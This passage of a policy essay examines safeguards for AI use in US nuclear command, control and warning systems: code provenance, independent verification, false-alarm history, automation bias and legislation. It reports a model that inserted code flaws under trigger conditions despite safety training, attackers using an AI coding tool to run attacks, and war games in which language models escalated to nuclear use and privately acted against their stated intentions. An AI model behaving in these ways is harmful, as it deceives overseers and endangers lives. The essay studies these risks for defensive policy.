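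The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted software development are fairly strict. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and remain accountable for it. A person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical functions. Teams must also record which models, versions and major datasets they used to write or test the software.

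No public rule deals specifically with AI-generated code in nuclear weapons or NC3, although the classified certification rules may include one. This matters because some of the general instruction suits the core badly. It tells teams to treat software as "never done", release updates often, and use existing commercial or open-source products before writing their own. That is sensible for a logistics app, but in the core every release is another chance for a flaw to enter, and every borrowed component brings in code whose origin may be unknown.

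In February 2026 the Pentagon also began looking for AI coding tools to deploy across the whole department, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks AI-Enabled Coding Tools*. An undated guide, DoD's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, advises programmers to treat a model's output like a junior developer's work and says that fully autonomous coding agents aren't ready for mission-critical use. Agents have improved a lot in the past year, so officials may soon revise that judgment.

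Human approval may catch fewer flaws than one would expect. Sandelin cites an experiment in which thirty professional developers reviewed a web application with seven known security flaws. On average they found a third of the flaws. Nobody found all seven, and one in five found none. If each reviewer independently had a one-in-three chance of spotting a given flaw, three reviewers would all miss it about 30% of the time ((2/3)³), and it would take twelve to get that below 1%. Real reviewers would do worse, because a flaw that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the others. Sandelin also reports that reviewers do much better when told to look for security problems, and telling them takes almost no effort.

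### Thompson's problem

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave a lecture called *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He showed that a corrupted compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run, could add a hidden flaw to a program whose source code was clean. The compiler's own source code could look clean too, because an earlier compiler had translated it and could have passed on the corruption. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

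Almost nobody can meet that standard. A government that wrote all its launch software by hand would still need a compiler, an operating system and chips, and probably couldn't make all of them itself.

A coding model is somewhat like a compiler that translates English into source code, with the advantage that people can read its output. But a compiler normally gives the same output for the same input, while a model may write something different each time, so a second team can't simply repeat the translation and compare the results. Sandelin describes research Anthropic published in 2024 in which a model wrote secure code under normal conditions but inserted flaws under particular ones, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. AI tools now also help build the next version of the same tools, which recreates Thompson's loop.

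### Records, rebuilds and second versions

The simplest safeguard is a record of where the code came from. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and a provenance record describes how it was built. If a certain model is later found to have written faulty code, investigators can use these records to work out where to look. The records don't show that any of the code is correct. Records of AI use also depend on tools and programmers noting it at the time, which Sandelin says hardly anyone in the supply chain now does. A contractor whose records never mention AI may therefore still have used it.

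Sandelin considers bans on AI-generated code unenforceable and warns that they lead programmers to hide their use of AI, since those who break the rule get more done. That is surely right for the software market as a whole, but it seems too pessimistic for a team of twenty people writing a small launch program on isolated computers with no AI model installed. The government couldn't prove afterwards that the team had written the program unaided, but it could control the conditions in which they worked. The team would still rely on tools from outside.

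Reproducible builds guard against tampering between the source code and the finished program. Two teams in separate places take the same source code, follow the same steps and check that their files are bit-for-bit identical. A mismatch means that something interfered with one of the builds or that the instructions were incomplete. A match doesn't rule out tampering, because two teams using the same corrupted compiler would produce identical corrupted programs. Using a second, unrelated compiler helps with that. But none of this would reveal the confusion between feet and metres, because both teams would reproduce it.

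A government could also have two teams write the program separately and compare the two versions' answers as they run. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object, all from the same specification. Most versions were very reliable over a million test cases, but several failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because people find the same parts of a problem difficult.

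AI could make such overlaps worse. Sandelin points out that nearly all coding tools rely on three or four underlying models with similar training data, so two contractors using different products may end up with the same errors. It would make more sense to have people write one version without AI. Even then, a disagreement between the two versions would show only that at least one is wrong, and a warning display needs a plan for what to show the officers until someone works out which.

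### Small programs and mathematical proof

Most of these measures work better on less code. If programmers leave one serious flaw in every 1,000 lines (a hypothetical but plausible rate), a system of five million lines has 5,000 flaws and a system of 10,000 lines has ten. Reviewers could read the smaller system several times. The main obstacle is that modern products include features nobody in the core needs, and removing them takes effort and sometimes the supplier's help. A core program that grows with every release is a warning sign, even if each addition was reasonable.

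Small programs also make formal verification practical. Engineers write a mathematical specification, then prove that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. The best-known example is seL4, the central part of an operating system, which Australian researchers verified in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took roughly twenty person-years.

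AI should make this much less work, because models have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. Writing these proofs may be the best use of an untrusted model for the core's software. The proof checker is a small program that follows fixed rules and rejects wrong proofs, so engineers who trust the checker don't need to trust the model that wrote the proof.

But a proof shows only that the code does what the specification requires. In October 1960, a new American warning radar in Greenland reported a missile attack when it received echoes from the rising moon, which its designers hadn't allowed for. If the specification had required the software to report any large object rising above the horizon on the side the radar faced, engineers could have proved that the software met it, and the software would still have reported the moon. Likewise, if the specification for the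 display update treated metres as feet, a proof would confirm that the software did the same.

People, including experts in both radar and software, therefore have to write the specification or at least read it line by line. They should also check it against real recordings that nobody used when writing it. A proof also depends on other assumptions, such as that the chip works as its manual describes. If engineers keep revising the specification to make the proof succeed, they may be proving something easier than what the officers need.

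### Refusing AI when attackers use it

AI models now find flaws faster than people can fix them. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, as Krebs on Security reported that month. VulnCheck also reviewed a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found, according to Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026). VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

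Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. That share has barely changed, but if it holds while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws will double too. Hackers are also using AI. Breaking Defense (2025) covered the first reported case in which they used a public AI tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, to run attacks largely autonomously, though people still made some of the important decisions. One of the article's concerns was how such attacks might affect NC3.

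Keeping AI away from the core's software can also make the core less secure. UNSW's *The security risks of not adopting AI and secure open source* (2026) argues that AI agents can check code continuously and suggest repairs far faster than human teams. If the core's owners refuse that help, an adversary could buy the same commercial components, search them with AI for months, and find weaknesses that the owners don't know about. The owners would also waste an advantage, since they have the source code and designs for much of the core and an attacker usually doesn't.

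Still, fixing a known flaw isn't always worth the risk. An attacker has to reach a flaw to use it, and the barriers around the core make that difficult. Each repair is also an update, which can introduce errors in all the ways shown in the table above. If nobody can reach the flaw in an old machine, leaving it alone may be safer.

A reasonable compromise is to use AI outside the core to look for flaws and have people make the changes with simpler tools. Engineers copy the core's source code to an isolated computer and let a model search it. The model must supply a test that demonstrates each suspected flaw. People run the test on a replica of the real system, decide whether the flaw matters, and write the repair themselves. Ordinary tools with fixed rules check the new code before a technician installs it.

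The search computer needs strong protection because it would hold the core's source code and a list of its unrepaired flaws. Using a company's online service would be reckless, since CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that partnerships with AI companies already spread sensitive data among more organizations, some with weaker security. But the laboratories have shown that a government can run a frontier model on an isolated classified machine. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, so it may already be doing something similar, but they don't say whether the AI only looks for problems or also changes code.

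Under this compromise, a model might still miss a flaw, and a corrupted model might conceal one, so a clean report should never count as evidence that the code is safe. Searching with several models and with conventional tools reduces that risk. A tired engineer might also copy the model's suggested repair word for word, which would bring AI-written code back into the core under a person's name. It would be safer to configure the model to report only the flaw's location and the test.

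The larger problem is that people repair flaws slowly, which is why so few of the flaws on Anthropic's list have a recorded fix. Letting the model write the repairs would clear the backlog sooner, and that is probably the better choice for an office system or a distant feeder. In the core, engineers could start with the flaws that data crossing the boundary can reach, and delete unneeded features instead of repairing them. If the backlog of reachable flaws still grows, the government has too few engineers or too much code.

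Keeping the core separate also requires engineers who can write and maintain its software without a model. The Pentagon's guide warns that programmers' skills may weaken as they move from writing code to reviewing it. The people who maintain the core would therefore need to keep writing some of its code themselves, even when a model could do it faster.

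## Protecting the warnings and advice that reach decision-makers

Even flawless software will display false information if that is what it receives. A government could isolate its warning system, write all its code by hand, and still brief its leader from a summary in which a general-purpose model had mistranslated a message or left out a doubt.

### From sensor to leader

Warning data from satellites and radars passes through software that combines it and reaches officers' screens very quickly. Intelligence takes hours or weeks and passes through many more people. General-purpose AI is more likely to be used in handling intelligence than warning data. But intelligence shapes how officers interpret a warning, so an old mistake in it can still matter during the few minutes of an alarm.

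Suppose a rival's commander sends this message: "If the exercise is cancelled, the launch units will leave their garrisons on Thursday." A model translates it and drops the condition. Another tool summarises the day's intercepts and omits a note that the recording was poor. Data-fusion software, which merges reports about the same event, counts the translation and an ally's report as two sources, although both are based on the same intercept. Analysts then judge it "likely" that the rival is dispersing its missiles. A planner asks a model to draft an option paper, and the draft contains three ways to respond to the dispersal but leaves out the option of waiting to find out whether it is happening.

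Anyone who read the original sentence could have corrected all this, but the leader sees only the option paper. That paper is also the hardest of these documents to check because, unlike a translation, it has no original to compare it with, so a reader can't tell which options the drafter left out.

Adversaries can add fabricated material from outside. Shanahan expects them to use language models for disinformation tailored to distort warning indicators, public opinion and even a military's internal messages. A forged message might have to fool people for only ten minutes. Officials who expect forgeries may also dismiss a real message. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues warn in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) that attackers who corrupt data can exploit this doubt and leave leaders unable to decide. Studying a suspicious message for signs of forgery is unlikely to show in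 time whether it is real. It is safer to check where it came from, for example by calling the supposed sender back on a line that officers already trust.

### Three false alarms

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. Interceptor aircraft took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without the president aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes they concluded that there was no attack. Realistic data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computer. NORAD later built a separate site for such tests.

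On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed missiles coming from submarines. The number of missiles kept changing, and screens at different command posts disagreed. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors had detected nothing. The warning computer constantly sent test messages to show that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failed chip that cost less than a dollar was turning some of the zeros into twos, and the fault returned three days later.

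The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that the warning was false, although the computer rated it as highly reliable. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He later said that he had been far from certain. Ground radars never confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile plumes. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack.

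In both American cases the sensors were right and the error arose between the sensors and the screens, which is where designers would now put AI that merges or summarises data. Officers discovered the error by bypassing the faulty equipment and asking the stations directly. In 1979 three command posts saw the same attack, but their agreement did not confirm it because all three got their information from one computer. Petrov had a harder problem because the sensor itself was wrong and the radars could not yet have detected a missile still beyond the horizon, so he had to rely on what he knew about American strategy.

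A second source is useful only if whatever fooled the first is unlikely to fool it too. This is much harder to ensure when one AI model processes the data from every sensor.

### What a second alarm is worth

An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose that each time officers check for an attack, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that one is under way. They have two sensors, each of which detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks.

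If one sensor gives an alarm, the chance of a real attack is still only about 1%, because false alarms are so much more common than attacks. If both give an alarm and their errors are independent, the chance is

(0.00001 × 0.99²) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99² + 0.99999 × 0.001²) ≈ 0.91, or about 91%.

Now suppose that one AI model processes the data from both sensors and its mistakes affect both, so a false alarm from one always comes with a false alarm from the other. The officer sees the same two alarms as before, but the second adds no information, and the chance of a real attack falls back to about 1%.

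Real systems would probably fall between these extremes. In 100 million checks there would be 1,000 real attacks, and both sensors would detect about 980 of them (990 if they always erred together). The number of false double alarms depends on how often the sensors share an error:

| Share of each sensor's false alarms that both give together | False double alarms per 100 million checks | Chance that a double alarm is real |
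|---|---|---|
| None | about 100 | 91% |
| 1% | about 1,100 | 47% |
| 5% | about 5,100 | 16% |
| All | about 100,000 | 1% |

If only one false alarm in a hundred has a cause shared by two sensors, the probability that an attack is real when both report one falls from near certainty to roughly 50%. Shared errors also make both sensors more likely to miss a real attack. If each sensor misses one attack in 100, both would miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but one in 100 if they always erred together.

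The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm, an estimate that comes largely from intelligence. Suppose the mistranslated message about the launch units convinced officers that the chance was 1 in 1,000 when it was really 1 in 100,000. A single alarm would then seem to raise the chance to 50%, when the true figure would be about 1%. Officers don't do this calculation during an alarm, and nobody knows the real probabilities. But officers do take a warning more seriously when they already expect trouble, so a bad summary and a bad sensor reading can reinforce each other even if different software produced them.

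Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to calculate such risks with event trees, which engineers use to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. In their example, an AI model reports a threat that doesn't exist. Other systems may correct the error automatically, or people may catch it by checking the original data. If both safeguards fail, the false threat reaches planners, who recommend strikes because of it. As an illustration, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year.

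That would be very hard to achieve. If a model invented one threat a year, and each of the two safeguards missed one in 100, the chance of a false threat reaching leaders would be about 1 in 10,000 per year. To stay within the limit, leaders would have to reject 999 out of every 1,000 false threats that reached them. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the safeguards fail independently. An officer who sees that the automatic systems have accepted a threat has less reason to check the original data.

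### How readily people accept a machine's advice

The last safeguard is usually a person, so it matters how often people accept bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as thoroughly tested or still in training.

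In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more willing to follow AI than none. These figures measure reliance rather than error, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right.

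In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguished good reliance on AI from bad. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds.

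This is encouraging for efforts to train away automation bias, but it doesn't prove that training works. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. The researchers still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores, but cadets may differ from other young people in ways the study did not measure.

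The experiment is also an imperfect guide to how people would behave in a warning centre. Its AI was wrong about half the time, while a good warning system might be right for years. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with ones whose accuracy varies. People might therefore check a better model less carefully. The experiment could not test errors of omission either. A warning officer could easily make one by failing to act because the machine gave no alert.

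In 2003, automation bias and errors in the automated identification system of Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two wartime accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Better individual judgment would help less if an organization's procedures told people to trust the machine.

Senior people may be more sceptical. Wehsener and colleagues ran an exercise in which AI researchers and policy specialists played national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. The players trusted human sources more than AI ones. Some pointed out that officials learn how much to doubt a human source but have no similar feel for an algorithm. Some were uncomfortable relying on the AI tools but willing to leave them running during the crisis to see how accurate they were. The report came out in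 early 2023, when few officials had much experience with language models, so later officials may be more trusting.

### Language models in simulated crises

Automation bias would be more dangerous if the advice leaned towards escalation. Several researchers have tested for this by running war games with language models.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a simulated world of eight nations. In each simulation, one model ran all eight nations for 14 turns, choosing each nation's moves from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model faced three opening situations, one of them without conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.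 The researchers caution that the wording of their instructions probably affected the results.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a more recent King's College London study that Peters cites, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. They then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from that intention. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

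At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation's random accidents made some of its actions more extreme than the ones it chose.

The scoring makes the 95% figure less alarming. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. The scoring therefore rewarded escalation. GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player in games without a deadline, and it lost every one it played against the other two models. This supports Vaddi's point that designers can build a game that makes nuclear use likely.

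The effect of deadlines is more worrying. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios also differed in other ways, and 21 games is a small sample. But nuclear warning involves very short deadlines, and a planning tool that seems cautious in a test without a deadline might not stay cautious when an officer tells it that it has six minutes left.

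Neither study had human players, so neither can show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Payne cites an earlier study that compared models with national security experts, using a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

None of this shows how a model would affect a real leader. The models in these games made the decisions, whereas an adviser answers questions from someone who can challenge the answer, consult other people or ignore it. The games also left out the staff who would edit the advice and the fear of real consequences. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested and may behave differently. The deadline result does suggest an easy test for any tool that drafts options, which is to give it the same problem with and without time pressure and see whether its advice changes. A change might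 be justified, but officials should know about it before a crisis.

### Persuasion

A leader may also accept weak advice because it is argued persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, an AI or a person tried to change a participant's mind about a British policy question. The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite debaters, who included four world champions. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7.

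The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a speaker had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that speaker's claims that were false.

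There are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to nuclear decisions. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted with strangers about domestic policy, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A tool that summarises intelligence has no such instruction, and a president has advisers who can object. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew the subject. Most of the effect was gone when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, but this is less reassuring because a nuclear crisis would probably be over by then.

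The finding about volume still suggests that AI-assisted papers should be short enough for someone to check. At two minutes each, 37 claims would take 74 minutes to check.

### Labels, originals and a team without AI

At a minimum, Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever analysts use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. But a simple "AI-assisted" label would probably not make readers much more careful. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

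Disclosure is more useful for tracing errors. A good label would identify the model, its task, the original material and whoever checked the result. It would also have to stay attached when someone copied a passage into another document. In the example of the launch units, such a label would have shown that a model translated the message and that no linguist had compared the translation with the original. Staff could also have seen when two assessments that agreed had relied on the same model.

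People will stop reading labels about AI use if every document carries the same one. Having no labels is also suspicious in an office with plenty of AI tools, because it probably means that analysts are not reporting when they use them.

A stronger safeguard is to keep one line of analysis free of AI. A small team of linguists and analysts would work from the original material and reach its own conclusion before seeing anyone else's. The team could not cover everything, so it should take the few questions that would most affect a decision, such as whether a rival is really dispersing its missiles. Warning data would likewise have at least one route from sensor to screen that uses only conventional software.

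A team working without AI would be expensive, slower than its AI-assisted colleagues, and sometimes wrong. A cheaper option is to compare several models. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, suggests using algorithms trained on different data, and wants warning systems to be able to work without AI. Different special-purpose models may well make different mistakes, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between general-purpose models, whose training data overlaps.

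When the team working without AI disagrees with the other analysts, leaders should hear both views and the reason for the difference, because a blended judgment would hide the warning that something may be wrong. If the team always agrees with the other analysts and starts to use their phrases, it has probably been reading their work.

Access to the original data allowed people to resolve the American false alarms, and it would be hard to replace. The system has to save the data before any AI processes it, or officers who think they are checking the original will be looking at the model's version. A president can't interpret an infrared signal, so trained people at the sensor stations need to be able to report directly to the warning centre. For intelligence, it may be enough to attach the original sentence and a linguist's name to any translation that supports an important judgment. If records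 show that nobody has opened an original for months, access to the originals is not providing a check on the AI.

Officers also need practice in disagreeing with the machine. A reliable system makes so few mistakes that an officer might never see one on duty, so trainers have to plant errors in exercises. The exercises also need cases where the machine is right and the obvious human judgment is wrong, or they will teach officers to distrust it. Trainers should count how often officers accept the machine's errors and how often they reject its correct advice. Where time allows, officers can write down their own judgment before they see the machine's output, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. This leaves a record of how often the two disagree and which was right. If the rate of disagreement falls close to zero, officers may have stopped checking the machine's advice.

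Such exercises could themselves cause a false alarm, because planted warnings are realistic false data like the data behind the alarm of 1979. Trainers therefore need separate equipment with no connection to the live screens.

### When the machine is right

Keeping AI away from warnings and advice also has a drawback, because people make mistakes that a machine might catch. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own wrong judgment. In the researchers' experiment, cadets rejected correct advice 229 times and accepted wrong advice only 20 times.

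Better software might have prevented some of the false alarms too. Conventional software could have caught the 1980 error by comparing the warnings on the screens with the sensor data. A special-purpose model might have recognised the sunlight on the clouds in 1983, but only if engineers had already collected examples of such reflections, which is unlikely with a new satellite system.

The safest way to get this benefit is probably to use AI as an extra check outside the path from sensor to screen. It would receive a copy of the original data through a one-way link and could prompt officers to look again, but it could not create or cancel an alarm. Suppose the AI flagged as doubtful 90% of the false alarms from the single sensor in the earlier example, and 1% of the real ones. The chance that an unflagged alarm was real would rise from about 1% to about 9%, but officers would still need a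 second sensor.

The checker could also do harm by casting doubt on a warning of a real attack. Officers might lose minutes they needed, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to learn how to trigger that doubt. According to Wehsener and colleagues, the Russian military worries about missing an attack as well as false alarms, so it might reject a tool that could delay a warning. To limit the danger, a flag from the checker should prompt a review of the original data while the warning continues up the chain as usual.

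The case for using AI this way is stronger in peacetime intelligence, where people have time to investigate what it finds. A model that compared old translations with the original messages could find mistakes that tired linguists had made, and a person could confirm each one before anyone relied on the correction. Such a check might well have found the missing "if" in the message about the launch units.

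## Rules, approvals, staff and suppliers

Unprocessed data feeds, one-way links and teams that work without AI all make work slower, so people will keep asking for exceptions. For example, a contractor who is running late may want a temporary cable, or officers on the warning floor may want the chat assistant that colleagues upstairs already use. The outcome depends mostly on who receives the request and whether that person is in a position to refuse it.

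### Who owns the boundary

One named official should be responsible for the whole boundary. If three offices can each approve a request, people will take it to the most willing one. In the United States the obvious candidate is the head of Strategic Command, who is already the single operational commander for NC3. But that officer also has to keep the nuclear forces working every day, and may be tempted to approve a tool that would help this week despite a risk that may never materialise. A second official, with a separate budget and no stake in the tool, should be able to refuse the request. The commander could then go ahead only if the secretary of defense overruled the refusal in writing.

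*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a similar Pentagon arrangement for autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military uses it. But if there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense alone can waive the whole process. The Pentagon must now tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give the reason and the expected duration. It doesn't have to report again if the waiver lasts longer than expected, a gap that Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to close.

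Exceptions to the boundary need an end date too. If officials granted two a month with no end date, 72 would be open after three years. If each lasted three months and officials renewed none, about six would be open at a time. If they renewed half, about 12 would be open, and if they renewed nine in ten, the number would climb towards 60. An end date is therefore not much use if renewal is a formality. Each renewal should require the same evidence as the original request, and a second renewal should go to a more senior official.

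The people who rely on the affected system need to hear about an exception first, so they know which feeds now pass through a model. Auditors and the responsible committees in Congress should also receive a list of open exceptions, including renewed ones.

Emergencies need a separate procedure, because a rule that stopped a crew from reconnecting a failed warning line would damage positive control. Two people on duty could have authority to open a connection that closes automatically after a few hours. That authority should cover only equipment that engineers have already tested for the purpose, so that crews don't try a new model during a crisis.

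### What American rules forbid

No public American law or bill assigns ownership of a boundary in this way. The main instruments are parts of two annual defence acts, a presidential memorandum, the directive on autonomous weapons, and several Senate proposals.

| Instrument | Status | Forbids or demands | Still permits | Leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 act | Law, as a statement of policy | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | AI in warning and communications | When a safeguard counts as compromised |
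| Section 1535, fiscal 2026 act | Law | A committee must plan for advanced AI | Existing uses | The policy, which the committee has to write |
| June 2026 memorandum | Presidential order | Faster adoption of AI that is controllable and accountable | Models from several companies | Details left to the revised directive |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy, with a revision ordered | Senior review of autonomous weapons | Weapons that choose targets after a person deploys them | "Appropriate" human judgment |
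| AI Guardrails Act | Bill | No AI launch or detonation of nuclear weapons | AI in warning and planning | How much influence AI may have on the decision |
| S. 4656 | Bill | No AI launch, and no AI selection of nuclear targets | AI in warning, after approval if officials designate it | What counts as selecting a target |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 draft | Draft | No AI in the decision to launch | AI in nuclear targeting | How much influence AI may have on the decision |

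Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA deals most directly with nuclear command. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the section's list of safeguards, which covers how weapons function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. These safeguards would arguably count against replacing a hard-wired launch key with one that software could imitate. But *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "sense of Congress", which is a statement of opinion and not a prohibition. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, reads it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic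 communications.

The fiscal 2026 act is mostly about preparation. Section 1535 creates a committee under the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. The committee must report by 31 January 2027 on how to adopt and govern advanced AI, including guardrails to preserve human decisions. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it has to meet only once every three months and gets no staff or budget of its own. By the end of June 2026, no public information showed whether the committee existed.

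Section 1533 requires a standard assessment of the AI models that the Pentagon uses, but the deadline for major systems is January 2028, and a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. A tool for a few dozen warning officers could fall below that threshold, even if much depended on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1532 bars models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from several adversary countries, with case-by-case waivers. This shows that Congress can write an exclusion rule, although this one depends on where a model comes from and not on what it would do.

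President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, by contrast, ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it "reliable, steerable, controllable, and accountable", as the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) summarizes it. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 so that AI respects the chain of command, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but each one also gives officials a chance to loosen the rule.

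Even a strict revision would do little for the core, because the directive is about weapons. A model that summarises radar reports doesn't select or engage targets, so a reviewer could correctly decide that the directive doesn't apply. The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also loose. It doesn't require manual control, and a person can satisfy it by studying the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

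Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* is the simplest of the Senate bills. According to her office's summary, it would ban AI from launching or detonating nuclear weapons, from mass surveillance of Americans, and from using lethal force without human involvement. On the same page, her office urges the military to adopt AI "at speed and at scale", so the bill is close to the launch ban that McGuire favours. Senator Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, but it doesn't define selection. If planners used a model to list which targets were still standing, as Vaddi suggests, they would probably strike the ones on the list, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the planners or the model had selected them.

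All these rules mainly address the danger of AI launching a weapon with no person in between. They do much less about distorted information. No statute or bill in the table requires any network, computer or data feed in the core to be free of general-purpose AI. S. 4656's limits on use don't distinguish a language model from a missile filter. The bill treats large general-purpose models separately only in requiring their makers to report security incidents.

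### The fiscal 2027 defence act

The Senate's launch ban could become law through the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included in its draft a flat ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee left out Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting. The draft would set up a repository for failures and near misses and write the review process for autonomous weapons into law. The House committee's draft was less detailed, but would require procedures to identify which commanders are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The full House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*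 (2026).

The House Armed Services Committee released a new text of the FY2027 NDAA on 8 December. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, calls it the final version, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version that day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. Both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it before it becomes law. If the launch ban survives, it will bind the Pentagon more firmly than section 1638 does, but warning officers could still use a general-purpose model.

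### One request under S. 4656

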